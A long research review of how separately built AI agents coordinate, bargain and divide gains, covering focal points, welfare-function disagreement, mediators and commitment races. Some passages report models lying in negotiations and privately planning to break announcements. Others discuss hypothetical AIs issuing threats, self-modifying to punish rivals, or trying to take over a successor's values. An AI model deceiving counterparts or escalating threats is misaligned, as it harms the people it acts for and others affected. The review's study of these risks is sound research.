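Most of the agreement between models exists even when they have no reason to agree. When they have to match, agreement rises by about as many percentage points as it does for people, and some of the changes are hard to attribute to habit. The number 1 made up 6% of the models' answers when any number would do, and 79% when they had to match. The letter E rose from 8% to 50%. The matching prompts also included an instruction to think thoroughly, but adding it to the ordinary question reduced agreement, so it doesn't explain the rise.

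Not every model responded this way. Claude 4 Sonnet agreed with its copy 89% of the time when it could give any answer, but only 79% when it was supposed to match. Gemma 3 27B agreed with its copy more than 90% of the time in all three conditions, even when it was supposed to differ. Failing to differ is a serious weakness in games like Chicken, where the players need to do different things.

The models' switch to the number 1 is still weaker evidence of reasoning than it looks. Schelling's puzzles and their usual answers have been in print since 1960, and the models may have learned that 1 is the usual answer in such games. They would then choose 1 only when the prompt mentions matching, just as they would if they were reasoning.

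A better test would change the partner. Suppose a model picks Toyota when it has to match another model. If it is reasoning about its partner, it should switch to Ford when told that the partner is an American. If it just has a habit for matching games, it will pick Toyota both times. To rule out a learned association between Americans and Ford, the experimenter could invent a group with unusual favourites, describe its members' past choices, and see whether the model uses them to make its own choice.

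Ballestero and colleagues told some models that their partner was another person and others that it was an identical copy. This changed the models' written reasoning but had little effect on how often they agreed with their own copies. Agreement rose by 1.7 percentage points when the partner was described as a copy, and by a statistically insignificant 0.9 points when it was described as a person. This measure would miss a change in which every copy switched from Toyota to Ford. The decisive comparison is between the models' answers and those of real people. The Nottingham prompt comes closer to the right test, since models switched to Saturday night when told about a local partner, but the prompt also specified what to base the choice on.

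*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) found a more striking failure to reason about the partner. In one of its games, Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob can guess which it is or decline to guess. A right guess earns the pair 10, a wrong guess loses them 10, and declining earns 0.5. Before Bob chooses, Alice can turn on a light as a signal without losing anything, give up 5 to show Bob the animal, or end the game, which earns 1.

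Turning the light on could mean cat or dog. If Bob is going to act on the light, using it is better than paying 5 to show him the animal only if Alice is more than 75% sure that he will read it her way. Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, noted that neither meaning was inherently better and then chose "on" for cat. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, called "on" for dog the natural convention. The pair would have earned 5 if Alice had paid to show the animal.

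Next, the researchers told each model that its partner was an identical copy. A model with a stable idea of what is natural should then be able to rely on it. GPT-5.2 acted as if it shared a convention with its copy, but it had none. It went from showing the animal about 75% of the time to about 5%, and otherwise turned on the light whichever animal it saw, so Bob could not tell from the light which animal it was.

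### When labels compete with payoffs

Labels are most useful when the players don't care which option they agree on. The economists Vincent Crawford, Uri Gneezy and Yuval Rottenstreich showed in 2008 that even a small conflict of interest can make labels much less effective. When they asked people in Chicago to match on either the Sears Tower or the less famous AT&T Building for an imaginary $100 each, 90% chose the Sears Tower, enough for pairs to match 82% of the time. When matching on one building paid one player an extra dollar and matching on the other building paid the other player an extra dollar, the rate fell to 52%, about what coin tosses would achieve.

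In an experiment with real money, 76% of players chose X over Y when both options paid each player $5, and pairs matched 64% of the time. The experimenters then added ten cents to one player's payoff from X and to the other's from Y. Most players chose the option that gave their partner the extra ten cents, so pairs matched only 38% of the time. When the difference was a dollar, most chose the option that favoured themselves, and pairs matched 46% of the time. Players now had a payoff difference to think about, and they no longer thought mainly about the labels.

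Isoni and colleagues found in 2013 that labels can still help people coordinate when their interests conflict. Their players sat on opposite sides of a table with discs on it and claimed discs without talking. If both claimed the same disc, neither got anything. Players tended to claim the discs closest to them, and this helped them coordinate even when it gave one of them more. Closeness may work better than the name of a building because it suggests which disc belongs to whom.

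Aharon and colleagues tested models on a similar game, the Bargaining Table. Two players each assign every disc on a 9×9 board to themselves or the other player. If they agree on a disc, the player it is assigned to gets its value, and if they disagree, both lose 20% of that value. Any assignment they agree on is an equilibrium. The researchers paired GPT-oss-120B with the recorded choices of students from an earlier experiment.

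Two students earned about 51 points between them, while the model and a student earned about 61. A program that gives each disc to the nearer player earned a combined 66 or 76, depending on its seat. The larger of two GPT-oss models did much better than the smaller, but longer reasoning again made no clear difference. So a model and a person can coordinate well when the cue is distance on a board, even though the same model matched people poorly on the Nottingham questions.

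But a selfish player can earn more by claiming every disc than by cooperating. A program that did so earned 37 or 40 points, depending on its seat, compared with 29 or 34 for the model in the same seats. It left the student with about −11. If both players claim every disc, they lose about 42 points between them. The students had made their choices in advance, so they couldn't respond to a player who claimed everything.

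Labels can prevent coordination even when players' interests coincide. Hayler and colleagues had models write programs for a game in which two players must pull the same lever. One lever pays 1.01, slightly more than the others, and a different lever has a big red arrow pointing at it. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the lever with the arrow in all six runs, while Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the one with the higher payoff. Either rule would work if both players used it, but these two fail to coordinate because one follows salience and the other follows payoff dominance.

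### Coordinating without a shared label

An agent that can't count on a shared label can choose a strategy that doesn't need one, such as paying to show Bob the animal. Hayler and colleagues wrote a short set of principles under which agents should avoid any convention that an equally good one could replace. They suggest that developers could agree on such principles without knowing what games their agents will face. Adding the principles to the prompt reduced failures in six of nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. The principles can also make agents too cautious, as in games where the players had time to develop a convention together but the agents kept taking the safe option.

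Agents that follow these principles also lose the benefit of labels they do share. In another of the games, programs written by different models coordinated almost perfectly by matching letters to numbers in alphabetical order. Methods that ignore labels get a lower payoff in that game. But alphabetical order can fail when agents use different languages, since "cat" comes before "dog" in English but "Katze" comes after "Hund" in German.

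Newer models do much better when they can test their strategies. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) asked models to write programs that would work with independently written partners. The models could run their programs against copies and revise them, but never saw the other programs. In one kitchen of the cooking game Overcooked V2, agents trained by ordinary self-play scored 154 with their training partners and −55 with agents from other training runs. Programs by GPT-6 Astra scored 138 with copies of themselves and 137 with independently written programs. Programs written by models from different companies also worked well together.

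Memory of the game probably doesn't explain this, since GPT-6 Astra couldn't correctly name any of the six standard kitchens, and the programs also worked in newly designed ones. Chirra and colleagues found that the programs took on complementary roles, anticipated their partners' responses and formed conventions as they played. This contradicts the general conclusion that language models are poor at coordinating with strangers. The result doesn't show how often these models would agree on a label, because a cook can watch the other cook and adjust, while the assistants in the Scheduling Game name a slot only once.

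Some conventions are too arbitrary to work out by reasoning or by watching others. In the card game Hanabi, experienced players agree beforehand on what each kind of hint means. Chirra and colleagues gave their agents a written description of one set of these conventions. The agents then played better with a bot that follows those conventions than earlier methods did, even though they had never practised with it.

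## Will separately built agents agree on what is fair?

The Hanabi agents could follow human conventions because someone gave them a written description. Companies whose agents negotiate with each other usually have no such document. Each company may train its agent to reach divisions the company considers fair, and when the players' positions differ, several divisions can reasonably be called fair.

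### Developers as players

Clifton (2020), in *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment*, treats the developers themselves as players. Each developer chooses which agent to deploy, and its payoff depends on how the deployed agents interact. Ideally, the agents' joint behaviour would maximise some measure of welfare that all the developers accept, and no developer could gain by deploying a different agent.

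Many combinations of agents can meet both conditions. Suppose two teams each train agents to play a repeated, lopsided version of Chicken fairly. One team's agents take turns winning, which gives the players average payoffs of 1.75 and 0.5 in Clifton's example. The other team's agents aim for equal average payoffs, so they play one outcome twelve times for every seven of the other. Each team's agents do well with each other and punish departures from their pattern. When agents from different teams meet, each may treat the other's pattern as cheating and punish it.

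Testing either agent with copies of itself would reveal no problem. Clifton concludes that developers can't judge whether an agent is safe without considering how the other agents work. Five years later, Hammond and colleagues wrote that developers were still building and testing AI systems in isolation.

Agents can also clash because they start from different beliefs, or priors. The standard theory of games with hidden information assumes a common prior, but separately trained agents may not have one.

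In Clifton's example, a target faces a threat that may be a bluff. Suppose the target would lose 20 by giving in and 100 if the threat were carried out. It should give in if it thinks the threatener is more than 20% likely to be committed to carrying out the threat. Suppose the target puts that chance at 10%, but the threatener thinks the target puts it at 30%. A committed threatener makes the threat because it expects the target to give in, the target refuses, and the threatener carries out the threat. This couldn't happen if both knew that they shared a prior, because at 30% the target would give in, and at 10% the threatener would foresee the refusal and not make the threat.

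Clifton suggests several remedies. The developers could build a single agent together. They could deploy separate agents but agree on how they all work, including how the agents punish departures from the agreement. Or they could agree only on procedures for the most dangerous encounters, such as a rule for judging whether a proposal is fair and a method for setting a common prior.

Clifton suggests that the agents use a shared formula to score beliefs by how well they fit evidence both agents can see, and that both then adopt the belief with the best score. Simply averaging the agents' reported beliefs wouldn't work, because the target of a threat would gain by understating how seriously it takes the threat.

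### Agents trained on different welfare functions

Clifton and others tested part of this argument a year later. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, used a game in which two players want to attend the same concert:

| | Bach | Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| Bach | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Stravinsky | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

An agent that wants the largest total payoff will aim for Bach, and one that wants to help the worse-off player will aim for Stravinsky. Nash's rule picks a shared coin toss between the two, which gives the players 3 and 1.5 on average.

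This kind of disagreement doesn't arise in symmetric games. If the two concerts were worth (3, 2) and (2, 3), every rule that treats the players alike would recommend a fair coin toss. Impartial rules can also exclude some demands in asymmetric games. If the options were (15, 10) and (1, 11), no impartial rule would favour (1, 11).

Stastny and colleagues trained agents on a repeated version of the concert game and on three other games. In one of their two learning methods, the designer chooses a welfare function, a formula for how good an outcome is for the players together. The agent learns to cooperate by that standard and to punish partners who defect. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and a similar coin-collecting game, agents typically cooperated even with partners from other training runs. In the two asymmetric games, agents did slightly worse with such partners when both had the same welfare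 function, and much worse when their welfare functions differed. In one of these games, agents sometimes punished partners for following a different standard of fairness, as if they had defected.

The researchers then gave each agent a set of welfare functions. Each agent drew one from its set, and drew again if its partner seemed to be following a different one. In the concert game, the agents failed to coordinate only when their sets did not overlap. But an agent that accepts either concert ends up at whichever one its partner insists on. Stastny and colleagues call this a tradeoff between robustness and exploitability.

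The developers therefore have to choose between an agent that insists and one that adapts. Suppose Row's developer prefers Bach and Column's prefers Stravinsky. If the agents play for long enough that early mismatches don't matter, and two adaptable agents are equally likely to settle on either concert, the average payoffs are:

| | Column's agent insists | Column's agent adapts |
|---|---|---|
| Row's agent insists | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
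| Row's agent adapts | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

This is a game of Chicken. A developer that thinks the other developer's agent is more than two-thirds likely to adapt should expect to do better with an agent that insists.

These were small games in which the agents knew each other's payoffs and the designers wrote the welfare functions by hand. Clifton later co-authored the work on programs that renegotiate after a clash. Renegotiation reduces the harm without deciding whose standard is right. Other researchers turned to language models, which have no explicit welfare function. Any ideas of fairness these models have come from the text they learned from and from later training.

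### What people consider fair depends on what they know

Economists have studied the same problem in people for much longer. In 1979 Alvin Roth and Michael Malouf had pairs of people bargain over lottery tickets. Each player had their own cash prize, and a player with 40% of the tickets had a 40% chance of winning it. If the two players didn't agree, both got nothing.

This design removes the need to guess how much each player values money. A player can only win the prize or get nothing, so on a scale from 0 to 1, a 40% chance is worth 0.4 to anyone, whatever the size of the prize. *Expectations and Reputations in Bargaining* (Roth and Schoumaker, 1982) explains that Nash's rule and others like it therefore predict the same division whether or not the players know each other's prizes.

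Whether players knew each other's prizes made a large difference. Players who knew only their own prize divided the tickets almost equally. When both knew both prizes, they moved towards equal expected winnings, which meant more tickets for the player with the smaller prize. If the prizes are $20 and $5, for example, an equal division of the tickets gives the players expected winnings of $10 and $2.50. For both to expect $4, the player with the $20 prize would get 20% of the tickets and the other player 80%.

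Roth and Murnighan (1982), in *The Role of Information in Bargaining*, used these two prizes and varied who knew what. The agreements depended mainly on whether the player with the $5 prize knew both prizes. They also varied whether the players had common knowledge of who had this information. The lecture slides *Nash Bargaining* give the share of pairs that failed to agree:

| Who knew both prizes | Common knowledge | Not common knowledge |
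|---|---|---|
| Neither player | 14% | 8% |
| Only the $20 player | 20% | 17% |
| Only the $5 player | 19% | 33% |
| Both players | 17% | 26% |

Failures to agree were most common when only the $5 player knew both prizes and the $20 player couldn't tell whether the $5 player knew them. The $5 player then had an argument for getting more tickets, but the $20 player couldn't check it. Two AI agents with private information about their owners could be in the same position.

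People also care about some kinds of equality more than others. In another experiment, the prizes were chips that the players could exchange for money. Players who knew how many chips were in each other's prizes, but not what the other's chips were worth, still divided the tickets about equally. They could have argued for equal expected numbers of chips, as others had argued for equal expected money, but having this argument available didn't noticeably affect the agreements. *Focality and equality efficiency tradeoffs in bargaining* describes equal money earnings as a powerful focal point in such experiments, but notes that equal earnings can mean a smaller total when players can't freely pay each other.

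Roth and Schoumaker then tested whether experience alone could change what people settle on. Both players knew both prizes, $40 and $10, and played 25 games. In the first 15, the players in two groups unknowingly faced a computer. From its play, one group learned to expect about 80% of the tickets for the $10 player and 20% for the $40 player, while the other learned to expect half each. In the last 10, these players bargained with people from their own group and could see each other's recent results. The two groups kept dividing the tickets differently, even though they were playing the same game.

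This is close to Clifton's picture of two populations with different training, each internally consistent. But Roth and Schoumaker didn't pair people from different groups, so their experiment doesn't show how often such pairs would fail to agree.

### How language models divide the gains

*The Illusion of Rationality* (Ríos, Manrique and colleagues, 2025) tested six models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic by having them haggle with each other over an item worth 40 to the seller and 60 to the buyer. Each model played 120 games in each role. If they had all aimed to split the gain of 20 equally, each would have averaged about 10 in both roles. Instead, Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to do better than its opponents in both roles, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet did well as a seller and badly as a buyer. GPT-4.1 mini did badly in both.

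Copies of the same model didn't consistently split the gain equally either. Sellers did better until the gain reached about 50 for Claude and 65 for Gemini, above which buyers did better. Final prices closely followed the seller's opening offer, with a rank correlation of 0.78 for Claude and 0.91 for Gemini, where 1 would mean that higher opening offers always came with higher final prices.

Ríos and colleagues describe these patterns as different equilibria. But they didn't test whether a model could gain by changing its strategy, so the patterns may just be habits.

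*Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) mainly examines whether stronger models take more, using over 5,000 games and more than 30 models. The models divided items, negotiated treaties, or decided together which public projects to fund. The researchers measured capability by a public ranking based on people's votes. More capable models achieved larger joint gains, but they also took more from weaker partners. Play shifted from fair to exploitative within the capability range of the leading models. Gaps in capability affected treaty bargaining the least. Letting models reason for longer didn't reliably help them bargain, and according to another abstract of the paper, greater capability didn't always help in the most competitive games either.

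These results depend on the standard of fairness used. The thesis version of *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (2026) compares payoffs with those given by Nash's rule in the item and treaty games, and by a cost-sharing rule in the budgeting game. In the concert game, a Row agent that always gets the Bach outcome receives a payoff of 4, while Nash's rule would give it 3. Yet the agent could be sincerely following the rule of maximising the total payoff. So a high exploitation score shows that an agent got more than a particular rule would give it, but not why.

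Models also differ in how much they gain together and how honest they are. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on negotiation cases from a business school course, producing over 25,000 transcripts, and collected 167 sessions involving students. In a job-offer case, 23 pairs of students achieved an average joint gain of 0.874 on a normalised scale. Two copies of GPT-5 achieved 0.960, two of Claude Opus 4.5 achieved 0.800, and two of Gemini 2.5 Flash achieved 0.754. With added prompts that made each model track the other side's aims and plan ahead, no model did significantly worse than the students. GPT-5 also negotiated against students in other cases and did as well as them or better.

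The joint gain doesn't show how the players divided it. Zhu and colleagues also found lying rates of about 40% for Gemini 3 Pro, 34% for GPT-5.2 and 32% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and much lower rates for xAI's models. Lying bears on fairness because two agents that accept Nash's rule could still fail to reach its solution if either misreports its preferences.

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people more directly. In groups of three, 216 people traded coloured chips whose value to each player was mostly private. The researchers repeated the same games with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, and purpose-built programs that estimated what the others would accept. In the version with three kinds of chip, people achieved 59% of the largest possible gain and GPT-4o 62%. Across the versions, the purpose-built programs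 achieved 74 to 80% and Gemini 42 to 45%.

Although people and GPT-4o did about equally well, they traded differently. People tended to offer one chip for one chip. Like Roth's players who didn't know each other's prizes, they chose an equality that everyone could see. The models often offered more chips than they asked for, sometimes five for one, and other models usually accepted. The purpose-built programs asked for more than they offered, and the other players often refused.

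Each group contained only one kind of player, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if a person bargained with a model. Qian and colleagues suggest that people might bargain harder once they learned that models concede easily. The two language models date from 2024, and newer ones may be less generous.

The experiments with mixed pairs show that models from different developers bargain differently and that stronger models often get more. They are weaker evidence that the models have different ideas of fairness, because payoffs also depend on skill. GPT-4.1 mini might have the same idea of a fair price as Gemini 2.5 Pro but be worse at getting it. To separate ideas of fairness from skill, researchers could ask each model to divide a gain between two strangers, varying what the model knows about them as Roth did, and then check whether pairs of models that recommend different divisions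 fail to agree more often.

### Whether ideas of fairness will converge

Developers train their models on much of the same text, so the models may learn similar ideas of fairness. Different models already give the same answers to many open questions, even when they have no reason to agree. Singh (2026), in *Conditional Graph Diffusion for Negotiation Support*, cites research by Bhattacharya and colleagues which found that fair bargaining by language models emerges from this early training. Singh also cites work by Lewis and colleagues in which further training to maximise reward destroyed the balance between the two sides. A company that trains its agent to win negotiations might therefore remove a standard of fairness that the agent would have shared with other agents. The training text also contains many ideas of fairness, including equal chances and equal money, so models that learn from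 it may still disagree.

Developers also have an incentive to avoid clashes. An agent that fails to reach deals is a poor product, and its developer can study how other agents bargain and adjust it accordingly. In the concert game, if one agent insists on its standard, the other does better by accepting it. But each developer would like the other to adjust.

Adapting also takes skill. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) found that language models could usually tell what the other side wanted but didn't use that knowledge to trade concessions over several turns. Opening offers and small accommodations influenced the deals more. Such an agent may avoid many clashes, but mostly by letting the side with the bolder opening offer set the terms.

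Developers can agree on a common standard more easily before they know which side their agents will be on. Suppose a company's agents play Row half the time and Column half the time, and the payoffs are in money. The company would average 2.5 if agents always chose Bach, 2.25 if they tossed a coin, and 2 if they always chose Stravinsky. Every company in this position would want a rule that maximises the total. But a company whose customers are all in Column's position would prefer Stravinsky, which would give it 2 where Bach would give it 1. And a company with the strongest model may prefer no standard.

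Even if developers agreed on what is fair, their customers might not. Qian and colleagues describe a study by Imas and colleagues in which people wrote instructions for agents that bargained on their behalf. Outcomes varied more than when people negotiated directly, apparently because the instructions reflected differences between the people who wrote them.

Agents will probably converge most easily on symmetric problems, where the impartial rules agree and an equal split is an obvious choice. Agreement seems less likely on asymmetric problems. Shared training gives the agents several standards of fairness to choose from, and each developer has a reason to favour the one that suits its customers.

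### Agreed procedures and mediators

If the agents' own ideas of fairness don't converge, their developers could agree on how the agents should negotiate. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) reports that structured protocols gave better results than letting language models talk freely. But the form of the procedure matters, because in the study of how models use what they know about the other side, a template for proposing trades made the proposals clearer but no more effective.

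A platform could also influence which agents people deploy. In *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, Madmon and Tennenholtz treat the choice of agent as a game, as Clifton did, and consider what a mediator could do. In one of their examples, two companies must each choose free-form or structured communication for their agents. They get 5 and 3 if both choose free-form, 3 and 5 if both choose structured, and each loses 2 if they choose differently.

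The mediator could promise a bonus of 8 to a company that chooses free-form while the other chooses structured. Free-form is then each company's best choice whatever the other does, so both choose it and the mediator never has to pay. The mediator could also promise the bonus for structured communication instead, so it decides which company gets 5. If it instead tosses a coin and recommends the same format to both, each expects 4 and neither gains by ignoring the recommendation.

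Madmon and Tennenholtz also used recorded payoffs from bargaining between 13 language models. Without a mediator, the only equilibrium was for one side to deploy Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the other Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The total payoff would rise by 11% if a mediating platform allowed only Gemini models other than Gemini 1.5 Flash. Allowing Gemini 1.5 Flash as well would create a second equilibrium, worse than the outcome without a mediator, so limiting the choice of agents can create a new selection problem. If the platform instead recommended pairs of models and gave out vouchers when both sides followed the recommendation, the total payoff would rise by about 30%, and the vouchers would cost about 10% of the original total. These results are calculated from average payoffs, and no companies made real choices.

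A mediator also needs its own standard of fairness. Singh's system, for example, recommends agreements that limit the gap between the two sides' payoffs, and their total payoff can be up to 3% lower than under Nash's rule. A party that expects to do better under Nash's rule could reasonably refuse to use the system.

Madmon and Tennenholtz acknowledge that mediation can make some parties worse off, and suggest requiring that it benefit everyone. Their first example shows how this requirement can conflict with maximising the total payoff. Two companies choose between expensive and cheap models, and one of them can add a tool that strengthens its bargaining position. Without a mediator, both choose cheap models, the second company adds the tool, and each gets 3.90. If the platform, acting as mediator, bans the tool, they get 4.62 and 3.85, so the total rises but the second company loses 0.05.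 If it also bans the cheap models, they get 3.91 and 4.23. Both companies are then better off than they were without a mediator, but the total is lower than with the tool ban alone.

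## Do binding commitments help agents choose or cause conflict?

Unlike mediation, binding oneself doesn't require the other players' agreement. Schelling (1956) argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* that bargaining strength often comes from "the power to bind oneself". Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party to forfeit $5,000 if the buyer pays more than $16,000 for it. The seller can then accept $16,000 or lose the sale. The commitment fails if the seller can find the third party and pay them a little to cancel the bet.

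In Chicken, a driver can do the same by throwing out the steering wheel. If Column sees Row do this, Column gets 1 by swerving and -9 by daring, so Column swerves. Row has chosen the equilibrium and gets 5. The drivers' payoffs now total 6, compared with about 5.3 in the mixed equilibrium, where they sometimes crash. So a visible commitment can increase the total even though it favours one side.

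Schelling also saw that binding commitments can cause conflict. If two people bargain by letter, and each offer becomes binding when its author signs it, both may sign before either letter arrives and be bound to incompatible positions. A party known to be out of reach has an advantage, because news of the other side's commitment can't reach and deter it.

### The commitment race

Suppose both drivers must decide whether to throw out the wheel before seeing what the other does. If only one does it, the other sees this and swerves. If neither does, they play the mixed equilibrium. A driver gains by throwing out the wheel if they think the probability that the other will do it too is below 7/37, or about 19%. If both do it with that probability, each expects about 2.35, compared with 2.67 if the wheels couldn't be removed. The power to commit therefore makes both drivers worse off.

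Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that advanced AI systems could face this problem on a large scale. The argument concerns agents that judge actions only by their expected consequences and ignore how a situation came about. Such agents threaten anyone they expect to give in, and give in to credible threats themselves unless their reputation matters enough. Each therefore wants to commit before it learns what the others have committed to. An agent that can predict others might learn their commitments just by thinking, so it also has a reason to commit before thinking for long.

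In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs each modify themselves to punish bullies severely. One defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution, and the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution as its limit. Years later they meet and end up at war, although neither set out to exploit anyone.

Kokotajlo considers the objection that people rarely carry out devastating threats, and replies that an AI may be able to bind itself simply by changing its code. An AI may also be harder to retaliate against and care less about its reputation. Kokotajlo holds these claims tentatively and isn't certain that the problem is big.

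An agent might avoid pressure from others by not modelling them until it has made its own commitment. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* made this argument about artificial superintelligence in April 2025. Its author soon found a potentially fatal flaw, but still thought the proposal might stop a small overlap between two demands from escalating into disaster.

The Center on Long-Term Risk gives a simpler example. Two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource, but each needs time to verify what the other has done. Both might lock in the demand before learning that the other has too.

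Faster verification would help here, but transparency can also make commitments more tempting. Clifton (2020) notes in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* that a country that watches its rival closely will probably notice if the rival starts building a doomsday device. But a driver in a game of Chicken has more reason to throw out the steering wheel if the other driver can see it. Hammond and colleagues similarly call credible commitment "dual-use" because an AI that can bind itself to erase private information is easier to trust, but the same ability could make extortion more effective.

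### Refusing to reward the commitment

Making a commitment helps an agent only if someone gives in to it. Some critics of Kokotajlo's argument therefore think that sensible agents would stay out of the race by making sure that nobody gains by exploiting them. Yudkowsky's approach to unfair offers suggests a way to do this. Suppose Column thinks it is fair for both drivers to swerve and get 3. If Row throws out the steering wheel, Column can swerve with a probability just under 6/7 and otherwise dare. Row then expects slightly less than 3, so committing gains Row nothing.

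This is much milder than the punishment in Kokotajlo's example, and it makes small disagreements less dangerous. In the earlier division of money, player 1 might commit to demanding the 66.7% that Nash's rule gives, while player 2 thinks player 1's fair share is the Kalai-Smorodinsky 61.8%. Player 2 then needs to refuse only slightly more than 7% of the time.

But against an opponent that has already committed in Chicken, Column expects -3/7 from this policy, when swerving would bring 1. Suppose every opponent would commit against a driver who always gives in, but some would swerve if they knew that Column might refuse. The policy is then better for Column on average than always giving in only if it deters more than 5/12 (about 42%) of opponents.

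Column's policy can't deter an opponent that can't verify it and expects Column to give in. An opponent may also have bound itself without looking, for the same reason Column did. DiGiovanni's objection to fair demands applies here, because the opponent can reason that it would lose bargaining power by adjusting to Column's policy. Such an opponent isn't necessarily foolish, since its commitment may have looked like a good bet at the time.

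### Committing on conditions

An agent could instead make its commitment depend on what others commit to. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) gives the example of a plan in which US states promise their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote, but only if enough other states make the same promise, so that no state has to act alone.

Conditional commitments can support cooperation where unconditional ones can't. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) points out that no unconditional promise by one player leads to mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but the players can sustain it if each promises to cooperate on the condition that the other does. Programs that read each other's code can make this kind of commitment.

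The two AIs that want 60% could each add a clause that revokes the demand if the other has made an incompatible one. Suppose a clash gives both AIs nothing, two revocable demands lead to an equal split, and an AI with a revocable demand accepts 40% from one with a fixed demand. Their shares in per cent are:

| | Second AI's demand is fixed | Second AI's demand is revocable |
|---|---|---|
| First AI's demand is fixed | 0, 0 | 60, 40 |
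| First AI's demand is revocable | 40, 60 | 50, 50 |

Choosing between a fixed and a revocable demand is another game of Chicken. An AI that wants the largest possible share on average should fix its demand if it is more than 80% sure that the other's will be revocable. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the same reason for doubting that conditions solve the problem, which is that each AI may fear the other will exploit a revocable demand by asking for more.

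When an opponent has committed first, an agent with a conditional commitment avoids conflict by giving in. The agent can also combine its conditional commitment with a policy of sometimes refusing to give in, but it then takes on the drawbacks of that policy.

An agent that makes a conditional commitment can't tell whether the condition holds if it can't verify its opponent. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* warns that revealing strategies or source code may be impractical, and that different agents may implement commitments in incompatible ways. An AI could let the other side inspect a copy of itself, but the other side would need evidence that the copy was genuine.

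### Agreeing on a safety net before making demands

A safe Pareto improvement can help even when agents' demands remain incompatible, because it makes conflict less harmful without settling who should give way. In an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk, two AIs are negotiating over the values of a successor. One demands a 50% share. The other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if refused. Both could keep their demands but agree that if talks fail, they will each try to take over without using doomsday devices.

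Neither AI has to accept the other's idea of fairness, so this approach suits AIs that reason differently about bargaining, but both have to take part. If one has already locked its successor into fighting whenever it gets less than 80%, and left no way to renegotiate, an offer from the other side has no effect.

Opponents that can't inspect each other could still use Sauerberg and Oesterheld's token games, which courts or the threat of a damaged reputation could enforce. This is more useful for companies that expect to stay in business than for an AI that expects to win a war and be accountable to no one.

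Agreeing on the safety net first can also raise demands, as in the Scheduling Game. Suppose the safety net gave each AI in the table above 30 after a clash instead of 0. An AI should then fix its demand if it is more than 50% sure that the other AI's demand will be revocable. Without the safety net, it would need to be more than 80% sure.

Surrogate goals may avoid this problem if the agent adopts them early enough. An agent that cares about the surrogate target has as much to lose from a threat against it as from an ordinary threat, so it has no reason to demand more. But a developer who sets the agent's demands first, knowing that threats will later target something the developer doesn't care about, can be reckless. The Center therefore thinks surrogate goals may work only if agents adopt them before making any other bargaining commitments.

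### When to commit

The main theorems on these devices don't show when agents should commit. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that players submit their programs simultaneously, which leaves out the central feature of a commitment race, where an agent announces its commitment early to influence what others choose. The Center on Long-Term Risk has unpublished work that drops this assumption, but it hasn't yet settled how the order of moves affects incentives.

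If agents have less reason to join such an agreement once another has moved first, waiting could mean losing the chance to make one. But committing early to the wrong thing could rule out later improvements. The Center gives the example of developers who strictly forbid their AI from changing its values without human approval. If a war then killed all the humans, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. The developers could have made an exception that let the AI adopt surrogate goals when it could not consult anyone.

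The Center expects AIs to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but doesn't think this is certain enough to rely on. It also warns that efforts to prevent hasty commitments could delay useful ones. Agents could reasonably compromise by committing early to procedures that make a clash less harmful and leaving their demands open for as long as possible. This still requires others to wait, and an agent may not want to if it expects a rival to commit soon.

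### Why rational agents may still fail to cooperate

DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Sufficient Conditions for Cooperation Between Rational Agents*, classify the reasons why agents that maximise expected payoff might still reach an inefficient outcome:

- **They can't make the necessary commitments.** In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, neither player can make its cooperation depend on the other's.
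- **They don't disclose private information.** A seller may hide how little they would accept, for example, and lose a sale that would have benefited both sides.
- **They miscoordinate.** Their beliefs lead them to play parts of different equilibria. This can happen when they want the same outcome, as when two people try to meet in New York, or when they want different ones, as in Chicken.

Conditional commitments address players' inability to commit. If players can make such commitments and have no private information, an efficient equilibrium always exists.

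When agents have private information, they also need a way to disclose it conditionally. Di Giovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, describe two countries on the verge of war. One could prove its strength by admitting inspectors, but they would also discover a weak point that the other country could attack. So it refuses, and the two countries fight if it is strong but the other thinks this unlikely. A conditional disclosure device lets the first country reveal the information only if the other country's device commits that country to cooperating. Di Giovanni and Clifton prove that equilibria with efficient outcomes then exist.

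But these games, like other program games, have many equilibria, so the players can still miscoordinate. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* concludes that commitment and disclosure alone can't solve miscoordination or what it calls conflict-prone preferences, such as valuing harm to others for its own sake. It adds that using these technologies may be risky early on, when several developers are competing to build powerful AI.

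### What current models do

The available experiments mostly test announcements that models are free to break. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three frontier models play six games for ten rounds each. In every round, each model wrote a private plan, made a public announcement, and then acted. Models that broke an announcement had usually planned to. In the conditions with the most deception, more than 90% of these deviations were already in the private plan. The same model could be completely honest in one game and break almost every announcement in another.

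Some models treated announcements as binding, while others treated them as nonbinding. When the two kinds of model played together, their payoffs differed from the first round through the tenth. A model that ignores announcements could be especially dangerous in Chicken, because it might dismiss a real commitment as a bluff.

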